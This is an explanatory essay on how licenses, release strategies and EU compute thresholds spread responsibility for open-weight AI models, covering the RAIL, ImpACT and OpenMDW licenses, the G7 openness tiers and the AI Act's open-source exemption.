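# License conditions and the allocation of responsibility in the release of AI models

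## Open release, closed release and what a license adds

In a closed release, the developer of an AI model keeps it on its own servers and offers access through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model as files that anyone can download, run and change, as DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States have done with large models. These files normally come with a license, a legal text that sets out what recipients may do with them. Many such licenses impose almost no conditions, but a developer could also publish a powerful model under a license that, for example, limits its use or requires recipients to test it, report accidents, pay, or compensate people the model harms. Whether such terms can work depends first on what the developer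 gives away by publishing the model.

### What publication gives away

The most important files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes them as billions of parameters that hold the model's knowledge in compressed form. The code around them sets the steps of the calculation, and the weights largely determine the result. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through the calculation and turns the result back into text. It can do this without contacting the developer.

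A company that offers a closed model adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), filters on requests and answers, and logs of who asked for what. It can change any of these at will, and it can close a customer's account. Someone who downloads a model's weights can build similar features or leave them out.

Publication therefore makes private use possible. A hospital can run a published model on its own machines without sending its patients' records to anyone, and a criminal can use one with the same privacy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer that has published weights can no longer monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. The largest models need a great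 deal of computing power, which limits who can run them privately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top of a common capability index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor twenty-three points below.

Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further (fine-tuning). A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents to make it better at the company's work, but the same technique can also remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and even harmless fine-tuning weakened it by accident. Only one skilled team has to do this, since it can publish the altered model for everyone else. Some providers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, which customers can also use to override safeguards,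 but the provider can still monitor what they do and revoke access.

A closed model has one seller, or a few that the developer has chosen. Any company with enough servers can sell access to a published model, and a customer who dislikes one host's price can switch to another or run the model in-house. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, counts this freedom among the main gains over closed models in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). The trade is already large. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten models with the highest volume in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. Having many hosts makes flaws harder to repair. The provider of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, but a fix to a published model reaches only those who choose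 to install it.

A developer can open a closed model later, but no one can take back a model once its weights are published. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. On this basis, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls managing misuse a shared interest of all countries, because the risks cross borders along with the weights.

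Both sides of the debate over open weights agree that a release cannot be undone. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models. The model set off a lobbying fight in the United States, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Meta and others signed, defends open weights but concedes that developers cannot control them after release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights, made the same point in his reply. The stakes of a mistaken release have risen as open models have improved. Mozilla estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a developer that publishes weights today may be publishing a model close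 to the best that exists.

### Degrees of release

Many arrangements lie between keeping everything and publishing everything. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put them in order on a scale of six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example at the time.
- Staged: the developer releases the system in steps. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms in between.
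- Hosted: people use the model through the provider's own interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- API: customers can build software on the model and sometimes fine-tune it, while the provider tracks what they do.
- Downloadable: the weights are public, or open to approved applicants, but other parts such as the training data may stay private.
- Fully open: every component is public. The research community BigScience released its language model BLOOM in this way.

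Each step toward openness makes outside research easier and control harder. Staged release is more a schedule for widening access than a level of access, and a developer may not be able to keep to it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the service was offered. Z.AI used a similar plan for GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

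A single scale also doesn't show which parts of a system are open. Nobel and colleagues separate eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer (the software through which people and tools meet the model), and human labor. Each can be more or less open, and companies open some while keeping others closed. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral 7B but declined to describe the training data. This breakdown is more cumbersome than Solaiman's scale but better suited to questions of responsibility, because different companies often control different components. Two products with identical weights can behave quite differently if their makers give them different tools, filters and permissions.

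Governments have settled on something simpler. On May 29, 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, approved a non-binding vocabulary for AI openness. The *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) has four tiers, all of them free of charge:

| Tier | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | License |
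|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Public | Public | Public in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Public | Public | Public, or a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Public | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Public | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, place or commercial scale |

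The "Open Source AI" tier broadly follows a definition that the Open Source Initiative completed in late 2024. Under that definition, a system is open source if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the definition also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data, though not the data itself, for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

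Purists object that nobody can independently replicate a model without its data. Pragmatists answer that data sets are enormous and that developers often have no right to share them. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the industry analysis firm RedMonk, finds both positions legitimate and impossible to reconcile. The G7 ministers moved some way toward the purists. The Open Source Initiative explains that under the G7 terms, a developer may provide a description instead of the data only where law or technology prevents sharing it.

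This dispute hardly matters yet for the most widely used models. RedMonk sorted 68 of them into the G7 tiers and found 28 closed, 20 in Open Weights AI, 20 in Weights Available AI and none in either of the open source tiers. RedMonk left out fully documented models, such as Olmo from the research institute Ai2, because it considered them uncompetitive.

In practice, a developer that publishes a leading model chooses between the two lower tiers, which can contain exactly the same files and differ only in the license. A developer that forbids even one use moves its model from Open Weights AI to Weights Available AI and gives up any claim to the open source label. Many people call any model they can download "open weight", whatever its terms, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026). This loose usage is reasonable for questions of safety, because a restrictive license doesn't make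 the file any easier to recall.

### What a license can do

Copyright law gives creators the exclusive right to copy and adapt their work, and a license permits others to do so if they accept its terms. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, so some newer licenses are meant to work whether or not it does. OpenMDW 1.1, which the Linux Foundation released in May 2026, grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together. Like the older permissive licenses MIT and Apache 2.0, it requires little beyond attribution.

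A license can also prohibit certain uses or require certain actions. Meta's license for its Llama models comes with a policy that lists prohibited uses. The GNU General Public License, a "copyleft" license for software, requires anyone who distributes an altered version to do so under the same license. A model license could similarly require recipients to run a safety test or report a serious accident.

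The remaining function of a license is to settle who is responsible or pays if something goes wrong. Permissive licenses are less neutral here than they look, because they favor the publisher. MIT and Apache 2.0 both supply the work "as is" and disclaim the licensor's liability, so between licensor and recipient, the recipient bears the loss. OpenMDW also protects publishers by ending the license rights of a recipient who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. Third parties injured by the model have not agreed to any of these terms.

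These functions are worth distinguishing because a clause may perform one without the others. For example, a ban on unlawful surveillance does not oblige anyone to look for it, and a duty to report an accident does not determine who will pay for the damage.

### Private licenses and government licenses

The word "licensing" also covers two different legal relationships. A release license is private, like a license to screen a film. The developer writes it, it applies to people who take the model on those terms, and the developer decides whether to act if someone breaks it. A government license is like a license to run a pharmacy. A public authority grants it, the activity is illegal without it, and the authority can refuse it, suspend it or punish violations. Its conditions can protect people who have no contract with anyone involved.

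A release license also applies to everyone who receives the model after publication, while government schemes usually apply to the developer beforehand and can decide whether publication happens at all. Nobel and colleagues point to California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 that would have tied safety certification to monitoring and other duties after release. In their reading, no developer of a frontier open-weight model could have met those terms, because it cannot update or police copies that others hold. Such a rule effectively bans open release even if its text never mentions a ban. A private license cannot do this because it applies only once the developer has decided to publish.

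### From developer to user

An invented case illustrates where duties might attach. A developer publishes a general-purpose model. A modifier trains it further on computer security work, which makes it better at finding weak points in networks and less likely to refuse requests, and publishes the new version. A host runs that version on its servers and sells access. A product builder buys access and makes an assistant for network administrators, with tools that can scan a network and run commands on it. A user then uses the assistant to scan a hospital's network without permission, and the scan brings down the appointment system.

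| Actor | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original training data, safety training, tests before release, the decision to publish and the license | Copies of the model once they are public |
| Modifier | The further training, any safeguards it adds or removes, the decision to pass the result on | The original training; what later users do with the new version |
| Host | Its servers, customer accounts, filters and logs, and the choice of models it offers | Copies that run anywhere else |
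| Product builder | The model's instructions, data, tools and permissions inside the product | The training of the model; the host's systems |
| User | The request, and what to do with the answer | Most of what happened before the request |

Each of them could have prevented the accident. The modifier could have kept the model's refusals. The host might have noticed odd traffic if it kept logs. The product builder was perhaps best placed to prevent it, since it could have limited the scanner to networks whose owners had consented.

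One party can hold several of the five positions. Someone who downloads the weights and builds a private tool is host, product builder and user at once, and may be the modifier too. No other party is then involved between the model's publication and the act. Under closed release, the developer is usually also the host, any fine-tuning runs on its machines, and it can cut off a product builder whose tools cause trouble. Publishing the weights divides this control among parties who may never have dealt with one another. Tse and colleagues say this shifts the burden of managing risk downstream, to users and communities. That makes it harder to apply the common principle that responsibility should follow control.

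### Two complaints

If the developer in this case had used the MIT license, the modifier would have had to keep only the copyright notice. The license would not have required the modifier to test the altered model, warn the host that the refusals were gone, or tell anyone after the hospital's system failed. The general law would still apply to everyone in the chain, and the user may well have committed a crime. But the license would add no duty of care, and the developer, which probably knew the original model best, would have disclaimed liability to those who took it. The complaint against permissive release is that it hands over a powerful capability without placing a corresponding duty on anyone.

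Critics of closed release object that it concentrates power. Solaiman warned in 2023 that the few organizations able to build the largest systems also gain influence over how those systems behave and over the direction of the field. The letter that Nvidia published in 2026 adds that reliance on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Its signatories have commercial reasons to say so, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and several others publish or host models. Amodei, whose company profits from closed access, nevertheless accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable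 models, open and closed.

Conditional release is an attempt to meet both complaints by publishing the weights with duties attached. A developer that has been too closed can publish its model later, but one that has published under a permissive license can only set stricter terms for its next model, because people who already have the old one keep the files and the permission to use them.

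## Restrictions on use and duties passed to later users

The best-known attempt to attach duties to published weights is the Responsible AI License, or RAIL. It lets anyone download, alter and share a model free of charge, but it forbids certain uses and requires each recipient to pass on the same restrictions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies and policy institutes had written dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody outside could enforce them. Developers who worried about misuse could withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2, or publish it without enforceable limits on its use. A license lets them publish the model and sue anyone who breaks the terms. BigScience wrote a RAIL for its model BLOOM in May 2022 and a general version for any model that August.

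### The parts of the license

BigScience (2022) modeled the grant of rights in OpenRAIL-M, the general version of the license, on permissive software licenses. Each contributor gives the recipient a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable right to copy, alter and distribute the model, and a license to any of the contributor's patents that doing so would infringe. The M stands for "model". RAIL explained when the license appeared that the name includes "Open" because people kept asking whether they could redistribute BLOOM.

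An attachment to the license lists thirteen forbidden uses, the first of which is breaking any applicable law. Some bans depend on the user's purpose, such as the ban on spreading false information to harm others. Others depend on the result, so a use that discriminates on a legally protected ground breaks the license even if nobody intended it to discriminate. The list completely bans giving medical advice and generating information for law enforcement or asylum decisions, such as predictions that someone will commit fraud. It also bans spreading machine-made content without disclosing that a machine made it.

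The flow-down clause defines distribution broadly enough to include running the model on a server and selling access to it. Its definition of a derivative includes any model trained on the original's output to perform similarly. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the recipient, but may otherwise choose the terms, including commercial ones.

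BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, and it required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A lawyer writing on the software company Sonar's site when BLOOM was new called the update clause perhaps the most radical in the license, because it gives an outsider control over running systems. BigCode, a research project that publishes code-writing models, dropped the duty to update. Its guide to its interim license, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, also acknowledges that the model has no built-in way to restrict use remotely. Only a host can cut off a user, by revoking their API key.

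BigScience included no clause that ends its license when someone puts the model to a forbidden use. The only express termination clause concerns patent suits, and it ends only the patent license. Because all the rights are subject to the license's terms, a developer could argue that a forbidden use falls outside the permission, but the user could point to the word "irrevocable" in reply. BigCode later removed that word in version 1 of its license and made compliance with the restrictions an explicit condition of the grant.

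### One restriction along the chain

A developer that publishes a language model under BigScience's license, which bans medical advice, has to do little beyond attaching the license. It accepts no duty to test the model for medical errors or to watch for medical use.

A developer who fine-tunes the model on nursing manuals so that it can give medical advice has arguably already broken the license, which counts fine-tuning as a use. If the aim is only to translate the manuals, the developer may publish the result, but must include the ban on medical advice in their own license, notify recipients of the ban, give them a copy of BigScience's license and mark the files they changed.

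A host that sells access to the new version is distributing it and takes on the same duties. It must also require its customers to comply, which it can do with a line in its terms of service, but it does not have to search their requests for medical questions. If a product builder then turns the service into an assistant for care homes, the builder is not allowed to offer a symptom checker, and the app's terms of use must repeat the ban. BigCode interprets its own license this way in its example of a company that builds a coding assistant on one of its models.

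A nurse at the end of the chain asks the assistant which of two drugs to give a patient and acts on the answer. This breaks the ban, and the license makes users accountable for the output they generate and how they use it. But if any company in the chain left out the ban, the nurse may never have seen or agreed to it.

Each party between the developer and the nurse mainly has to copy a clause into a contract, and none has to check whether anyone follows it. The Sonar analysis predicted that the medical ban would still have some effect, because hospitals and device makers employ people to read such terms, but that the harassment ban would have none, because serial harassers don't read licenses. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that it is also unsettled who in such a chain could sue.

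### A duty to report

People can comply with a ban by doing nothing, and breaches usually happen out of the developer's sight. A positive duty requires an act, so neglect is easier to see. The research institute Ai2 included such a duty in its ImpACT licenses, announced in August 2023 (Ai2, 2023).

Ai2's ImpACT licenses come in three versions, for low, medium and high risk. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, by Dumas, Nam and colleagues, describes how lawyers, ethicists and scientists at the institute assign them. The group scores the likelihood and impact of six kinds of harm, from discrimination to malicious use, and considers how novel the release is. Recipients of a low-risk model or data set may pass on both the original and anything they derive from it. At medium risk they may pass on only what they derive, and at high risk they may use both only internally.

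Under Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), anyone who alters a model or data set must tell the institute in writing what the altered version is for before releasing it. Ai2 calls this a Derivative Impact Report and may publish it. Dumas and colleagues hoped that the reports would also cover funding, energy use and the origin of the data. The license ends for anyone who sues another party over what that party disclosed in its report, a term meant to encourage candor.

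The penalties are also firmer than BigScience's. A licensee in serious breach has thirty days after notice to fix the breach. After that, Ai2 can end the license, and the licensee must then delete its copies of the original. If the breach was a forbidden use, Ai2 can also publicly name the violator. Dumas and colleagues intended this kind of community pressure to be the main means of enforcement, supported by lawsuits.

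| | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 | ImpACT, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | 13 | 14, several of them narrowed to intentional harm | 6 |
| What recipients must pass on | At least the same restrictions | The same restrictions, or similar ones that serve the same purpose | The same restrictions |
| What a modifier must do | Mark the changed files | Document the changes at least as well as the original | State the changes and report the intended use before release |
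| What ends the license | A patent suit, for patent rights only | A patent suit, for all rights; compliance is a condition of the grant | A serious breach that continues thirty days after notice |

The reporting duty is modest. Ai2 says the form takes a few minutes, and it covers intentions rather than test results. An accident does not trigger a report. The flow-down clause covers only the forbidden uses, so someone who alters an already altered model may not owe Ai2 a report. BigCode's documentation duty might do more for safety in some cases. In the hospital network case, it would have required the modifier to describe the further training, which could have warned the host that the model now refused fewer requests.

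The Sonar analysis suggested that license drafters consider requiring transparency instead of particular conduct. Regulators could then use the information, and a software author would not have to act as a regulator.

### Spreading safety practices like free software

Unlike a RAIL, the GNU General Public License (GPL) extends beyond the licensed work, because anyone who distributes a program that includes GPL code must put the whole program under the GPL. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak proposed a safety license that would spread in the same way. Researchers constantly build on one another's code and models, most of which have permissive licenses. If most of that material came with a viral safety license, a company could use it only by committing to certain practices, such as an audit by a safety organization. The makers of the first system with general human-level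 ability would then be more likely to follow those practices, since they would probably have built on shared work.

Vendrov and Kozak wanted the license to combine broad principles with specific, enforceable clauses. They also considered letting later versions of the license override earlier ones, because researchers have yet to invent many of the safety measures that will matter. They admitted that this clause might deter so many users that the license would be impractical.

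A commenter on the post objected that large companies carefully avoid GPL software and write their own closed versions instead. The commenter doubted that any shared AI code could be good enough for Google to accept such a license in its own systems, since Google has more data and engineers than almost anyone. The Sonar analysis raised a similar problem for RAIL, arguing that a company can escape the license if it can afford to retrain the model from scratch.

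Vendrov replied that companies fear the GPL because it would make them give away their proprietary software, while most safety clauses would add only a small cost. The exception would be a clause letting an outside body rewrite the terms later. Another commenter added that companies could keep all their profits as long as they followed the safety rules, and that they have their own reasons to want those rules. The original objector largely accepted this.

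The reply is persuasive about why companies avoid the GPL, but less persuasive about whether they would accept a safety license, because even a small burden matters when a rival model of similar quality comes without it. Companies do accept unwelcome terms for software they cannot easily replace. According to the Sonar analysis, Linux forced corporate lawyers to accept the GPL, and the analysis suggested in 2022 that Stable Diffusion and BLOOM might do the same for RAIL. A viral safety license would need a model that is similarly hard to replace, and its developer would have to keep improving it faster than competitors that use permissive licenses.

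### Sharing within a regulated circle

*Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy*, another post on the same forum, proposes replacing the developer's terms with those of a public body, an arrangement it calls "regulated source". A publicly accountable regulator would set standards for uses of AI and for the organizations behind them. Everyone who met the standards, and nobody else, could access the code and related knowledge. The regulator could also compel those with access to share with one another, so no company would gain much by racing ahead alone.

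The post compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The author recognizes that the comparison fails on an important point, because the agency appears to have no power to make anyone share privately developed technology. The author also wonders why discussions of licensing advanced models left out the idea, and whether it has drawbacks that would explain this.

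Leaks are one likely drawback, because every new member holds another copy of the weights. A single leak would turn regulated sharing into open release without even a license. The proposal does avoid the objection about large firms, since they would have no choice, but only a government or a treaty could impose it.

### How many models carry restrictions

RAIL spread quickly in its early years. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, who include several of RAIL's founders, counted licenses on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. They found 209 RAIL models in September 2022, 1% of those with a license. By January 2024 the count had risen to 41,700, or 24.0% of the 174,163 licensed models, which put RAIL second only to Apache 2.0.

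These figures overstate RAIL's importance in two ways. First, RAIL ranked only fourth when licenses were compared by downloads instead of number of models. Second, text-to-image models were the largest group using RAIL because many hobbyists had modified Stable Diffusion. The flow-down clause required those hobbyists to keep the restrictions, so one developer's choice probably accounts for a large part of the total.

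RAIL's share then fell. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had licenses. RAIL covered 12.1% of the licensed models and open source licenses 61.5%. That is nearly 80,000 models, so the use of RAIL had grown, but far more slowly than the library.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a better measure of what people use, because it examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licenses, mostly Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with use restrictions, including RAIL, Meta's Llama license and DeepSeek's own agreement. Google's Gemma models, a further 3.4%, came with a separate use policy.

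RedMonk's even split between unrestricted and restricted open models, described earlier, makes restrictions look more common. But RedMonk sorted a much smaller set of models, and its restricted tier also includes licenses that limit the scale of commercial use rather than users' conduct.

### Three developers that changed course

Ai2 dropped its ImpACT licenses within a year. It had released Dolma, a large data set for training language models, under an ImpACT license in August 2023 and planned to use the licenses for its OLMo models too. When it released the models in early 2024, developers could use them "unfettered", in the words of OODA Loop's *AI2 open sources text-generating AI models*. On April 15, 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a data license that requires only attribution.

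Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that the institute changed the license because researchers were using Dolma in ways it had not expected, such as predicting what data closed models had trained on, and needed more flexible terms. Ai2 did not report that the restrictions had failed to prevent misuse. Ai2 let people who already had Dolma use it on the new terms.

DeepSeek released its V2 and V3 models under an agreement that prohibited certain uses. In January 2025 it released R1, its reasoning model, under the MIT license, describing the change as a way to provide clear, open access. It also allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs. However, DeepSeek could not lift restrictions set by other developers. It had made some smaller models by training existing ones, including Meta's Llama, to reason like R1. Chae and colleagues note that these remain subject to the original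 models' terms as well as the MIT license.

Stability AI moved away from RAIL licenses but continued to restrict use. In 2022 it released Stable Diffusion under a variant of BigScience's license. RAIL's *FAQ* records that this variant omitted the restrictions on unlabeled machine-made content and on impersonation, though these are among the most obvious misuses of an image generator. In June 2024 the company released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a license that required commercial users to pay. Users protested, and a month later the company made the model free for small businesses but kept its acceptable use policy.

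Others in the field were also dissatisfied with such terms. In August 2024 the Linux Foundation took on the Open Model Initiative, a project to build models under irrevocable licenses "without deletion clauses or recurring costs", according to FOSS Force's *Linux Foundation Announces ‘Open Model Initiative’ to Promote Openly Licensed AI Models* (2024).

Ai2 changed its license terms to make research easier, DeepSeek to gain wide adoption, and Stability AI because it needed income. Each developer had more to gain from the change than from keeping a RAIL, and each seems to have faced no legal or customer pressure to keep one.

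### The case against use restrictions

A model whose license restricts how it is used does not qualify as open source, because open source licenses may not discriminate against fields of endeavor, even weapons research or gambling. This rule lets people use software for purposes its developers did not foresee or would not have chosen, and it spares users from checking each component for use restrictions. BigCode accepts that its license fails this test, but says people can still reuse, sell and adapt its models freely, except for the uses the license prohibits.

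The rule also causes problems for developers who want both the label and the restrictions. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models, 19.2% of Chae and colleagues' sample, mostly under Apache 2.0. It also has a usage policy on its website, which neither the licenses nor the models' documentation mentions. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant and complete list of redistribution conditions do not allow for such a policy. Someone who breaks the policy but keeps the Apache notices may therefore have done nothing legally wrong.

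A more practical complaint is that the restrictions are vague. The law on crime and product liability takes up hundreds of pages, and according to the Sonar analysis, probably no one can reduce it to one page of restrictions without making them both too broad and too narrow. BigScience's ban on content that would "disparage" others could cover a harsh restaurant review. The analysis also raises the question of whether a company may combine models that have different lists of restrictions. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar terms, an emphasis on restriction and unclear drafting create a legal risk that real open source licenses do not.

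The people who wrote the RAIL licenses take this complaint seriously. BigCode narrowed several clauses in its license, including its ban on medical advice, which covers only advice intended to replace a professional's. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and grouped them into 22 types. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The researchers proposed standard wording from which developers could choose, and built an online generator with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People made just over 300 licenses with it in fourteen months. Standard wording would let lawyers learn one set of terms instead of dozens, but courts would still have to decide, case by case, what counts as disinformation.

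The objection about power is harder to answer. A private developer decides which conduct to forbid, without a vote or an appeal, and its terms apply to everyone who uses the model. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work that finds such rules defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong.

BigCode replies that the people who make a model should do what they can to prevent harm from it, especially where it performs too poorly for a use. Contractor and colleagues go further and see licensing as more democratic, because it lets many developers define responsible use for their own systems while legislators catch up. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a translation model that makes many mistakes, which is harmless for leisure but dangerous for medical documents. Developers know about such limits when legislators do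 not, and a general law can hardly set them for each model.

This reasoning supports restrictions that follow from a model's technical limits. It offers much weaker support for ImpACT's ban on military surveillance, or for any other clause that expresses a political judgment, because knowing how a model works gives a developer no special authority on defense policy. The argument about democracy also depends on having many developers with comparable influence. When a handful of companies make the models that most people use, their lists of restrictions come closer to legislation.

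### OpenMDW as the permissive alternative

Some complaints about model licenses are unrelated to restrictions. Apache 2.0 and MIT predate modern AI and were not designed for weights or training data. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation launched OpenMDW in 2025 to fix this without restricting use. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* explains that one OpenMDW file covers everything the developer releases under it, from weights to documentation, for any field of use. The developer also places no conditions on the model's output, whereas BigScience's restrictions apply to the output wherever it is used.

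Nvidia, the license's most important adopter, told the Linux Foundation (2026) in May that it would use the license for future releases in four of its model families. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a census by the project, counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under the license at the end of August, excluding copies and conversions made by other people. Nvidia published 30 of the 48, so the license still depends heavily on one company.

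The Linux Foundation has also asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the OpenMDW license. In Dolan, *For Approval*, the foundation affirms that the license does not discriminate against fields of endeavor. Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review* dates the request to August 2026.

RAIL's drafters can accept most of what OpenMDW offers and still object that it does nothing about misuse. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had adopted use restrictions, and a common theme was the tension between wanting to publish and worrying about what people would do with the result. Without a restrictive license, a developer with those worries may not release the model at all. That argument for restrictions was stronger in 2022, when few comparable models were available. Now anyone turned away by a restriction can download a permissively licensed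 rival. McDuff and colleagues conceded in 2025 that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking" and warned that cynicism about the licenses would grow without such tools.

Chae and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. They rewrote Apache 2.0 for models, with terms for weights, output and data similar to OpenMDW's, and made a use policy a binding part of the license. They respond to the concern that this would discourage innovation by arguing that the people who build on models are experts who can handle such terms, and that governments may impose heavier rules if developers do nothing. Their license would resolve the conflict in Qwen's terms, but Qwen would no longer be open source. Alibaba has so far avoided that outcome by keeping its use policy out of the license.

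## Matching obligations to what a model can do

BigScience's license bans the same thirteen uses whether it covers a small translation model or one that rivals the best closed systems. Ai2 did vary its terms with risk, but its staff scored each release by judgment. Many developers can follow duties that grow with a model's power only if there is a trigger, a stated condition that brings heavier duties into force. The European Union relies mainly on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI and others have tested models for particular dangerous abilities. Another approach is to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a release policy that combines testing with marginal risk.

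### Training compute

Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that computers perform while a model learns. Developers often estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Making a prediction takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to correct the prediction takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

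The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market, for example by harming public health or security. Training takes 6 operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs 300 billion operations per token and reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. A model half that size could train on about 67 trillion tokens before reaching it. This calculation covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute, so a developer near the threshold has to add any later stages of training.

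A lower threshold, 10^23 operations used in training, helps determine whether the rules for general-purpose models apply at all. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it exceeds this threshold and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

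The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. Compute measures what went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. DeepSeek trained smaller models to reason like its larger model, R1, using a fraction of the compute needed to develop that ability. A finished model can also do better on a hard problem if it runs for longer, which doesn't increase its training compute. A dangerous model can therefore stay below a fixed compute threshold.

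A harmless model can exceed a training-compute threshold. The European Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the lower threshold, which is not general-purpose because it can do only one kind of task.

Under the Act, a provider whose model crosses the 10^25 compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case, but the outcome can still depend on the model's abilities. Compute is a reasonable first filter, and much better than revenue, which doesn't measure danger, but it would be too crude as the only test.

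### The European exemption for open source models

A provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Under the exemption set out in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider of an open source model is excused from both documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

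To qualify for the open-source exemption, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer may not monetize it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's guide, *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the developer loses the exemption if the license limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or requires companies above a certain number of active users to obtain a further license. The license may include a copyleft clause, or let people put their own modified versions under closed terms. Whether a RAIL qualifies is less clear, because it allows commercial use but forbids some uses.

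The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, however open the license. Anyone can inspect a published model, which makes some of the paperwork redundant, and the Commission justifies the exemption partly by this transparency. But publishing a model does not show how much it would help someone plan an attack, and it does not alert the authorities when something goes wrong. Providers of models with systemic risk must therefore test them, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke harmful behavior. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

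Some of these duties are hard to apply to models with open weights. Security against theft matters before publication but has little purpose once anyone can download the weights. A developer without access to users' logs will learn of many incidents only from the news. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, therefore directs developers of open models toward safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

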